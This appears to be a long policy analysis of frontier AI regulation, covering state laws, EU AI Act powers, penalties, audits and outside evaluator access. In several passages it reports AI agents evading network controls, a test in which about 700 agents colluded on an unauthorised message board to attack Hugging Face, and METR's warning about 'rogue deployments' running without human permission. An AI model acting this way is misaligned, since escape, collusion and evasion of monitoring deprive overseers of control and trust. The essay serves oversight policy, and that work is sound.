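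The state laws share much of their wording. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it defines its own capability thresholds, tests models against them, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new model, the developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It can do this in a system card. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, but they must report serious incidents, as large developers do.

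None of these laws specifies where a threshold should be. An official who suspects a developer's cyber threshold is too high can read the company's definition and a summary of the test results, but has no right under SB 53 to see the test logs.

### Which incidents count

The three state laws share a narrow definition of "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's most capable model, the company would have no duty under this definition to tell the state until somebody was hurt.

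One part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face might qualify, since the evaluation was meant to test hacking and not escape. But OpenAI would first have to decide that its agents had been deceptive and that the risk had materially increased. A company that honestly concluded otherwise would not have to report the incident.

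A narrow definition helps a small office by limiting the reports it receives to serious ones. But near misses are among the most useful evidence for setting a threshold, because they show what models can do before anyone dies.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can tell officials things that companies would leave out of a summary. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to punish or gag a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but the term includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds the software for cyber tests and notices that nobody gave the model a debugger might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but weak elicitation like this may not violate any law, so the engineer could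 be unprotected in the case where the information would be most useful. Both states' provisions also refer only to employees, which leaves out the staff of outside testing firms.

Illinois and California's SB 53 both require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and update the reporting employee monthly, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) cites these requirements as going beyond California's protections. California's protections are arguably stronger in court, because an employee who shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal shifts the burden of proof to the company and may recover legal fees. The whistleblower section of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) has no such clauses, though the state's general Whistleblower Act still applies. New York's amended RAISE Act (New York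 State Senate, 2026) has no whistleblower section.

### The EU's power to ask

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and any further information needed to show compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

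Before the Commission could demand access to frontier models, it depended on companies' goodwill to examine them, even though the EU already had a law covering them. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not secured access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that the British institute was the only public body to have tested Mythos directly.

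The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and it sent its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq. Some requests asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in the AI Act, the recipient of a simple request does not have to reply but must not mislead. However, Mondaq draws that distinction for AI systems and describes the requests to model providers as binding.

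Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent the two companies safety questions after the summer's break-ins. Both had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient. Under SB 53, California's officials would have had no equivalent way to follow up. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, including some from Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not published the replies, so outsiders can't tell whether they were better than what companies had disclosed voluntarily.

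Officials must also be able to recognise a bad answer. The Commission has a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise it. It is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what companies tell it (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise). These environments will be most useful if the office can also get versions of the models without their safeguards.

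### "Trust but verify"

The main argument for the American approach is that it avoids two risks. Detailed rules written now may lock in bad practices, but if governments wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie guide, makes this case for SB 53. Under the law, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and the accumulated evidence informs later, firmer rules. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

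This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, and AEI, from a free-market position, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces detailed rules. But the argument describes SB 53 less well. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and lets the attorney general sue, but it gives neither the right to test a model or inspect a company's records before a lawsuit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concluded that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

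The Carnegie analysis acknowledges that California will still need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. Its case therefore depends on the second half of the slogan being put into practice before the first half does damage. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also found the law limited, scoring it as only partly or vaguely in line with ten principles. The principles come from the analysts' own framework, so the score measures how far SB 53 is from their ideal more than how well it works.

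### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use their most capable systems internally before anyone outside sees them. These internal versions may have no refusal training, and may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. They also don't produce the complaints, news stories and independent tests that public models do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes the resulting circular problem, in which regulators can't demand the facts that would establish their authority.

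Suppose a company trains a model with three times the computing that SB 53 specifies and uses it only to write the company's own software. The law covers the company, since it applies to anyone who has trained such a model. But California keeps no register of covered developers, and SB 53 gives officials no power to ask how much computing a company used. The attorney general could sue the company for failing to publish a framework, but would first need grounds to believe that it had exceeded the threshold, and the figure that would show this is in the company's records.

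This hardly matters for the best-known developers, because nobody doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic has trained such a model. It matters more for the next company to reach the frontier. Registration in New York and Illinois will help, since a covered company that fails to register will be breaking the law. According to the same analysis, however, a register identifies developers but not the systems they run internally. New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

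The EU AI Act narrowly exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but it is less clear how far its other duties apply inside a company. Euronews reported that legal experts disagree over whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents. A US federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials request code, data and model weights, but they would have to know which company to ask, and the bill's enforcement provisions apply only after a company releases a system externally.

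Companies can retrain and reconnect an internal model every week, but the state laws call for a summary about every three months and don't define which changes require an earlier one. A model that crossed a cyber threshold in the second week of a quarter could be in daily use for eleven weeks before the state heard of it. California also lets the company choose another "reasonable" schedule, while in New York the office has to agree to any change.

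A legislature could let officials ask any company that buys or rents a great deal of computing for the size of its largest training run. Officials would not first have to show that the law covers the company, which they may be unable to do without that number. They could check the answer against records from chip sellers and cloud providers. Companies that turn out not to be covered would only have to send one truthful letter. California has taken a step in this direction. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's law and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

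### How disclosure can fall short

A developer may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own security, public safety or national security. These reasons are sound, since the exact tasks and prompts in a cyber test could help an attacker, and publishing them could let future models learn the answers. But readers need the same details to judge the quality of the test. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full version for five years. None of the state laws requires developers to send the full version to officials automatically, though officials could read it without making it public. New York could come closest, because its office may add reporting duties by rule, including a duty to submit the framework.

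The laws also give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine. A developer that promises to give every model a hundred attempts at each cyber attack breaks that promise by stopping at fifty, but if it promises only "appropriate elicitation", it could probably stop at ten. Developers have up to 30 days after changing a framework to publish the new version with a justification. A company could therefore raise a threshold shortly before a release and explain why some weeks afterwards, though its report at release must still summarise the assessment. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" may help if the office enforces it.

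The summaries cover only what the company decided to measure. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment has nothing to send. The worked model showed why some companies might prefer not to know. The framework is a partial safeguard, since a company that never tests its models will probably breach its own stated procedures, but the company wrote those procedures and chose the tests.

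Even a small staff could read what developers disclose. If ten developers each published four 250-page system cards a year, one specialist reading 50 pages a day would finish them in 200 working days, which a state can afford. Checking the cards is harder because it takes access to the model, computing power and a skilled team. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes, which could pay for some of this work without a vote on taxes each year. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can compare claims across models more easily.

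### What companies have filed so far

By early December 2026, the public had seen frameworks and system cards. Companies were already publishing many of these before SB 53 required them to, but under the law they can no longer quietly stop. Nothing was yet due in New York or Illinois.

Filings that go only to officials are harder to assess. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents, with the information anonymised and combined. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incident reports it has received. Even afterwards they may learn little, because hiding the identity of so few companies means leaving out most of the useful detail. According to the headline of an article linked from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs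 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. The notification itself is not public.

The public has learned more from OpenAI's voluntary reporting. In September the company disclosed that another agent had got around its network controls, although nobody had been hurt and California's definition may well not have covered the event. Anyone could read the account, including rival developers with similar weaknesses. But a company that reports voluntarily decides which incidents to include, how to describe them and when to stop. The statutes bind the company, but they cover few incidents and keep the reports from the public. A legislature could combine the strengths of both by requiring companies to report any escape from a test environment, or any theft of model weights, whether or not it caused harm, and to publish an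 account once they had fixed the weakness.

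## Penalties for misleading statements, and audits of what companies report

A developer that must publish its risk assessments can still publish a misleading one. If it cares only about money, a penalty will deter it when the chance of having to pay, multiplied by the size of the penalty, exceeds what it gains by misleading people. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning for crime in general in 1968, and it gives a rough test of whether the fines in AI laws are large enough to deter developers.

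### How large a fine would have to be

SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. In August 2026 Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. That is about $1 million every eight minutes. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's current rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $1.95 billion. But the Act counts the previous financial year's turnover, so if a company's revenue had grown fivefold to that rate, its cap would be about $390 million.

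Suppose a false below-threshold finding lets a company of this size release a model 30 days early, and the model adds 5% to its revenue. The company would gain about $267 million in revenue. The Californian fine would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. The EU fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above 14% under the higher cap or 68% under the lower one. The profit would be smaller than the revenue, but even half the gain would be more than a hundred times the Californian maximum.

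A company is also less likely to pay a fine than to have its false statement noticed. Suppose there is one chance in five that an official or employee spots the falsehood, an even chance that the attorney general then sues, and an even chance that the suit succeeds. The company would pay one time in twenty, so the expected cost of a $1 million fine would be $50,000.

Legislators chose these low caps. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also cut its maximum fines tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each one after that. Because the same fines apply to a developer that breaks its own framework, a low cap at least limits the incentive to write a vague one. Legislators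 could keep that benefit by leaving the fine for breaking a framework small, and deter lying with a much larger one.

Besides the fine, a developer that lied about a weapons test might lose customers, staff and influence in Congress, and these losses could easily exceed $1 million. But they depend on people finding out, so they make detection more valuable without making it more likely.

### What the laws forbid

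The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The Illinois General Assembly copied both the ban and the exemption, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, the ban covers all frontier developers, but these fines apply only to large ones.

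New York's amended law also bans false or misleading statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the fines. Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, while California's has no such clause.

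Because of the good-faith exemption, the ban can punish a company for hiding what it knows about a model's capabilities, but it does little about weak elicitation. Suppose a developer gives its model ten attempts to break into a protected network, without a debugger, and then reports that the model can't do it. The exemption probably applies if the developer's staff believed this and other companies test in the same way. If an internal message shows that the model had succeeded on an eleventh attempt, the developer probably loses that protection.

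Kartik's model, which adds a cost of lying to the cheap-talk model, helps explain what this exemption gives up. If every exaggeration hurts the developer, its reports become precise again, inflated by a predictable amount that the regulator can subtract, except near the top of the scale, where developers run out of room to exaggerate. If the harm to the developer grows with the square of the exaggeration, the inflation is at most *b*/*k*, where *b* is the developer's bias and *k* is how much a lie hurts the developer compared with an equally large miss in the threshold. With *b* at 0.1 and *k* at 1, the developer exaggerates by no more than 0.1. With *k* at 0.1, the inflation could span the whole scale, and most reports would bunch at the top. Exempting reasonable statements sets *k* to zero across the range of answers that a reasonable tester might give, so within that range the regulator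 again gets only vague reports.

There is still a good reason for the exemption. Without it, a company could be fined for publishing an honest estimate that turned out to be wrong, and its lawyers would tell it to publish less.

The EU's clause is stricter. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. An omission or a sincere but careless answer can therefore lead to a fine. The clause covers what a company tells the Commission, but not everything it says in public.

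### Federal liability in the United States

In September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An investigation creates no liability by itself, but the FTC can demand documents, and it enforces a consumer protection law that bans deceptive business practices. A company can break that law without meaning to deceive anyone.

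The deception has to concern something that matters to customers. A false claim that filters block requests for cyber attacks might qualify, while a misleading score on a virology test may matter little to somebody buying a coding assistant. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and then seeks fines if the company breaches it. These fines can be very large, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. An FTC order about safety claims could therefore deter a developer far more than SB 53 does, but only after a first offence.

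Securities law adds liability for misleading investors, including those who buy shares in private companies. A fraud claim generally requires intent or recklessness. But when a company first sells shares to the public, it is liable for material errors in its registration statement even if they were honest mistakes. This will apply to Anthropic if it goes ahead with its listing. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million, 200 times SB 53's maximum for one violation, to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. It neither admitted nor denied the charges. These laws protect shareholders, though, who may benefit from a threshold that is too lax until there is a disaster.

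Lying to a federal agency is also a crime, even in voluntary communications. Employees who deliberately gave CAISSI false test results could go to prison. Prosecutors would have to prove that the employees knew the results were false, so this law doesn't cover careless testing either.

### Lighter treatment for companies that report themselves

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how a regulator can get companies to report their own violations without weakening deterrence. If a company that breaks a rule has a 5% chance of paying a $100 million fine, staying silent costs it $5 million on average. If the regulator charges slightly less than that to companies that confess, the company has a reason to come forward. It still expects to pay about $5 million for breaking the rule, so it has no more reason to break it than before. The regulator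 also saves the cost of investigating companies that have already confessed. If the regulator forgave the whole fine, a company could break the rule, confess and pay nothing.

Neither California's nor Illinois's law contains such a discount. With the figures above, a developer that discovers it has broken its own framework risks $1 million by admitting it and expects to lose $50,000 by keeping quiet. Officials can consider how severe a violation is, and they might be lenient with a company that confessed, but the company can't count on it.

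Under the EPA's Audit Policy, in place since 1995, a company can avoid the part of a fine that reflects how serious a violation was if it finds the violation through its own checks, reports it promptly and fixes it. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, so that violations don't become profitable.

The evidence on the policy is mixed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies disclosed were mostly minor, such as faulty paperwork, compared with those the EPA found itself. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that plants were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that plants that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and that the agency then inspected them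 less, though these plants may have been improving anyway. The results still suggest that a discount works best alongside inspections, and that a regulator shouldn't expect companies to report their worst problems voluntarily.

An AI regulator could offer the discount only to developers that report a problem before an auditor or official asks about it. This would be especially useful for elicitation mistakes, such as running a test without the right tools, because the company's own staff are most likely to notice them.

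### The Gujarat experiment

Audits make false reports more likely to be detected, but only if the auditors are honest. The Indian state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to new audit rules for two years.

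Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so an auditor could not win business by being lenient. Every auditor received the same fee from a central pool, and the fee was enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the audits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these back-checks.

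Auditors reported that 7% of plants under the old rules exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from their chimneys, but back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as if they had started from a passing result and varied it slightly.

The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, so the difference came more from incentives than from the character of particular auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015.

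The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. Truthful reports also worked because the regulator could act on them by closing a plant or cutting off its water and electricity, which it did mostly to extreme polluters. In a separate experiment with the same regulator, published in 2018, the researchers doubled the rate of inspections. Compliance rose only slightly, apparently because the extra inspections found few extreme polluters.

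Unlike this market, AI has only a handful of large developers and few competent auditors. Random assignment would mean choosing among perhaps three auditors, and the same firms would be paired repeatedly. A chimney reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about catastrophic risk. Back-checks could still work for factual claims, for example by rerunning a sample of cyber tests to check whether the developer made a hundred attempts with the tools it described.

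Financial auditing is a less radical model, in which the client still pays the auditor. After the Enron scandal, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those in countries that barred its inspections. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that back-checks help even when companies choose their own auditors.

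### Audits of AI developers

| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new rules | Random draw | Central pool | Pollution against the legal limit |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework |
| California, SB 813 | Developer, if it takes part | Probably the developer | Compliance with state law, or an advanced safety standard |
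| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Developer | Developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer | Whether the framework is adequate |
| White House accord, 2026 | Probably the company | Probably the company | The company's internal controls |

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Governing (2026) reported that it passed the House 110–0 with the backing of AI companies. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is allowed to see unredacted documents and must list its staff, its methods and any conflicts of interest.

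These rules stop a developer from paying directly for a favourable report, but the developer can still replace an auditor that writes an unfavourable one. If an annual audit costs $3 million and the auditor hopes to keep the work for five years, it has $12 million in future fees at stake after the first report. No one is required to check the auditor's work, and checking it would be difficult because the developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents. Even officials who ask for the report get a redacted version.

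The act limits the audit to its section on safety frameworks, which leaves out the separate duty to report incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the act. The section on safety frameworks also bans misleading statements, so an auditor should have to consider whether the developer's claims about risk are true. This could be the most valuable part of the audit, if auditors treat it as part of their job.

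An Illinois auditor does not have to decide whether a threshold is in the right place. If a developer's framework promises ten attempts at each cyber attack, the developer complies by making ten, even though a hundred might have shown that the model was over the threshold.

The audit report also creates a legal risk for the company. Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises developers, warns that audits may become "roadmaps for regulators" and that their findings could be used as evidence in court. It suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege in audits. This advice is sensible for a client, but it gives companies a reason to keep candid assessments from the auditor. Lower penalties for faults that developers themselves report to the auditor would partly counteract this.

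Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat model without building a large agency. The state will already be charging large developers a share of the cost of running the law. If it also collected the audit fees, it could assign auditors itself and pay them from one fund. It could still let a developer object to an auditor with ties to a rival.

### Licensed verifiers

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813, approved on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), is a voluntary framework under which a state agency sets requirements for "independent verification organizations", according to the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney. A legislative analysis of the bill defined these organizations' audits as checks against either state law or an advanced safety standard. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, according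 to CIO Dive. The two laws should make it easier to identify a competent auditor, but a developer can avoid assessment by not taking part, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would go further. According to the opinion newsletter amuse on X, its requirements would depend on the developer's size. Large developers would be audited yearly for compliance with their own frameworks. Very large ones, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. That organisation would judge whether the developer's framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including when the company uses the model internally.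 DLA Piper (2026) reports that a new Virginia law requires state officials to study whether such a system is feasible.

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of these American schemes that clearly requires someone outside the company to assess whether its thresholds are good enough, but it lets the developer hire that person. If an auditor falsely reports that a company made a hundred attempts, the logs can prove the report wrong. An auditor who generously calls a threshold "adequate" probably can't be proved wrong. Letting developers choose their auditors is therefore most dangerous when the auditor is judging whether thresholds are adequate, which is also the judgement that matters most. If the Commerce Department assigned auditors as well as licensing them, it would remove much of this problem.

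Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, compares private AI testers to the credit rating agencies that, before the financial crisis, gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities sold by the banks that were paying them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. That approach requires standards specific enough to test against, which don't yet exist for most dangerous capabilities.

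The newsletter mainly warns of the opposite problem, that a few licensed firms will become a bottleneck. It recommends that verifiers publish their waiting times, give written reasons for rejecting a framework and let developers take valid evidence to another verifier. Written reasons would let outsiders challenge lenient verdicts as well as harsh ones. Letting developers switch verifiers is riskier because they could more easily shop for a friendly one. The bill would at least have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, review the verifiers' capacity and independence every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks outside audits alone are not enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

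### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor or ignored the findings would not be breaking the law.

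Under the deterrence condition, the penalty for leaving the accord is therefore zero, apart from embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure may matter a lot to companies that need government contracts, but it needn't depend on whether their safety reports are accurate. However, a company that stays in the accord and says publicly that an outside auditor has approved its controls makes a factual claim to customers and investors. If the claim is false, the FTC or shareholders may be able to act on it, even though nobody can enforce the accord.

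## Independent evaluators and government testing laboratories

An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, but checking whether a model really falls below a capability threshold usually requires testing by someone outside the company. Independent evaluators do this, or review the developer's own claims about risk. Some are non-profits or businesses, and others are government laboratories such as UK AISI and CAISI. A well-documented case from the car industry shows what outside testing can achieve and what it depends on.

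### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. Regulators normally tested cars on rollers in a laboratory. The council expected the American versions to be clean and hoped to show European regulators what was possible, not to uncover fraud.

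Under the university's contract, worth about $70,000, the engineers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them around California, and took one to Seattle and back. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests on rollers. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and updated the cars' software, but California's regulators retested them and found that they still polluted too much. In September 2015, while regulators were withholding approval of its new diesels, the company admitted that its software recognised a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test.

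The engineers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to get the cars, and they tested them in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. They were also backed by regulators who could keep the next models off the market.

AI evaluators are rarely so well placed. METR lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations on its website since March 2023, and marks only three as having no company involvement. All three covered Chinese models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can also test an American model once it is on sale, but they can't test it before release or with its filters removed.

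### What an outsider needs from the developer

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for testers, based on what they can do with the model, what the company tells them and how long they have.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without refusal training or filters | Also further training, and the probability of each possible next word | Also the model's internal workings |
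| Information | Outline of training topics and safeguards, brief statements about the company's own tests | Also how the company ran its tests | Also full internal reports, transcripts and details of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates | Big jumps in capability | Releases that depend on the result |

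At AL1, testers can check a cyber finding by running their own hacking tasks with the filters off, but if the model fails, they don't know how much better it would do with more elicitation. At AL2, they can train it further on hacking problems and see whether it then succeeds. They can also use the model's output probabilities to estimate how often it would give a rare answer. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, testers who can only ask questions need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, while testers with the probabilities can calculate how likely it is almost immediately. At AL3, they can look inside the model for signs that it is holding back.

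More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. For example, a tester who has two days can make little use of 500 pages of internal reports. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means, though it treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations. In 2025, UK AISI and the British evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no case up to January 2026 in which an outside evaluator got full internal access to a closed model.

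Developers have reasons for caution, since testers who study the safeguards closely learn how to get past them, and a model's output probabilities can reveal its size. Charnock and colleagues answer that testers can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, and that AL2 is already feasible. They also acknowledge that the developer may keep changing the model during a longer test, so the findings may apply to a version that nobody will use.

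### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies instead of single models. METR published the first result, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May 2026. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could use. METR then wrote a public report on all four companies. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but did not need their approval.

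METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think such a deployment could survive serious efforts to stop it, but expected that to become more plausible within months. The warning still looks well founded, even though OpenAI's agents were taking a test rather than doing ordinary company work when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

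METR disclosed the concessions it had made to get this access. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned such changes only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with them.

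The silent exit recreates the problem in Dye's model of disclosure. Outsiders can't learn anything from a company's absence, because they can't tell whether it withdrew or METR never asked it. The exit also removes comparisons that would have been useful to a regulator. If three companies make a hundred attempts at each cyber attack and the fourth makes ten, comparing them is the quickest way to find the weak test.

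### The Hugging Face inquiry

After the July attack, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research. According to CNBC, two METR employees and a contractor worked on the report. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI let the investigators examine internal records. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was their technical contact.

The public already knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible when the investigators published their findings in August. The findings added that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked and were less interested in stealing the answers. The scale of the attack matters for a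 cyber threshold because a test of one agent working alone does not measure what 700 can do together.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have disclosed if nobody else had been writing one. The investigators called their work brief.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator has standing access to resources inside a developer, such as desks, accounts and internal models. In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise for his company.

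Anthropic first brought in the consulting company Accenture as an independent evaluator and then added METR. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions publicly without revealing what they cover.

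Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. There are good reasons for secrecy about biology, since a careless report could help somebody make a weapon. But Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 was among its closest judgements, and the outsiders best placed to dispute it can publish only with Anthropic's consent. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

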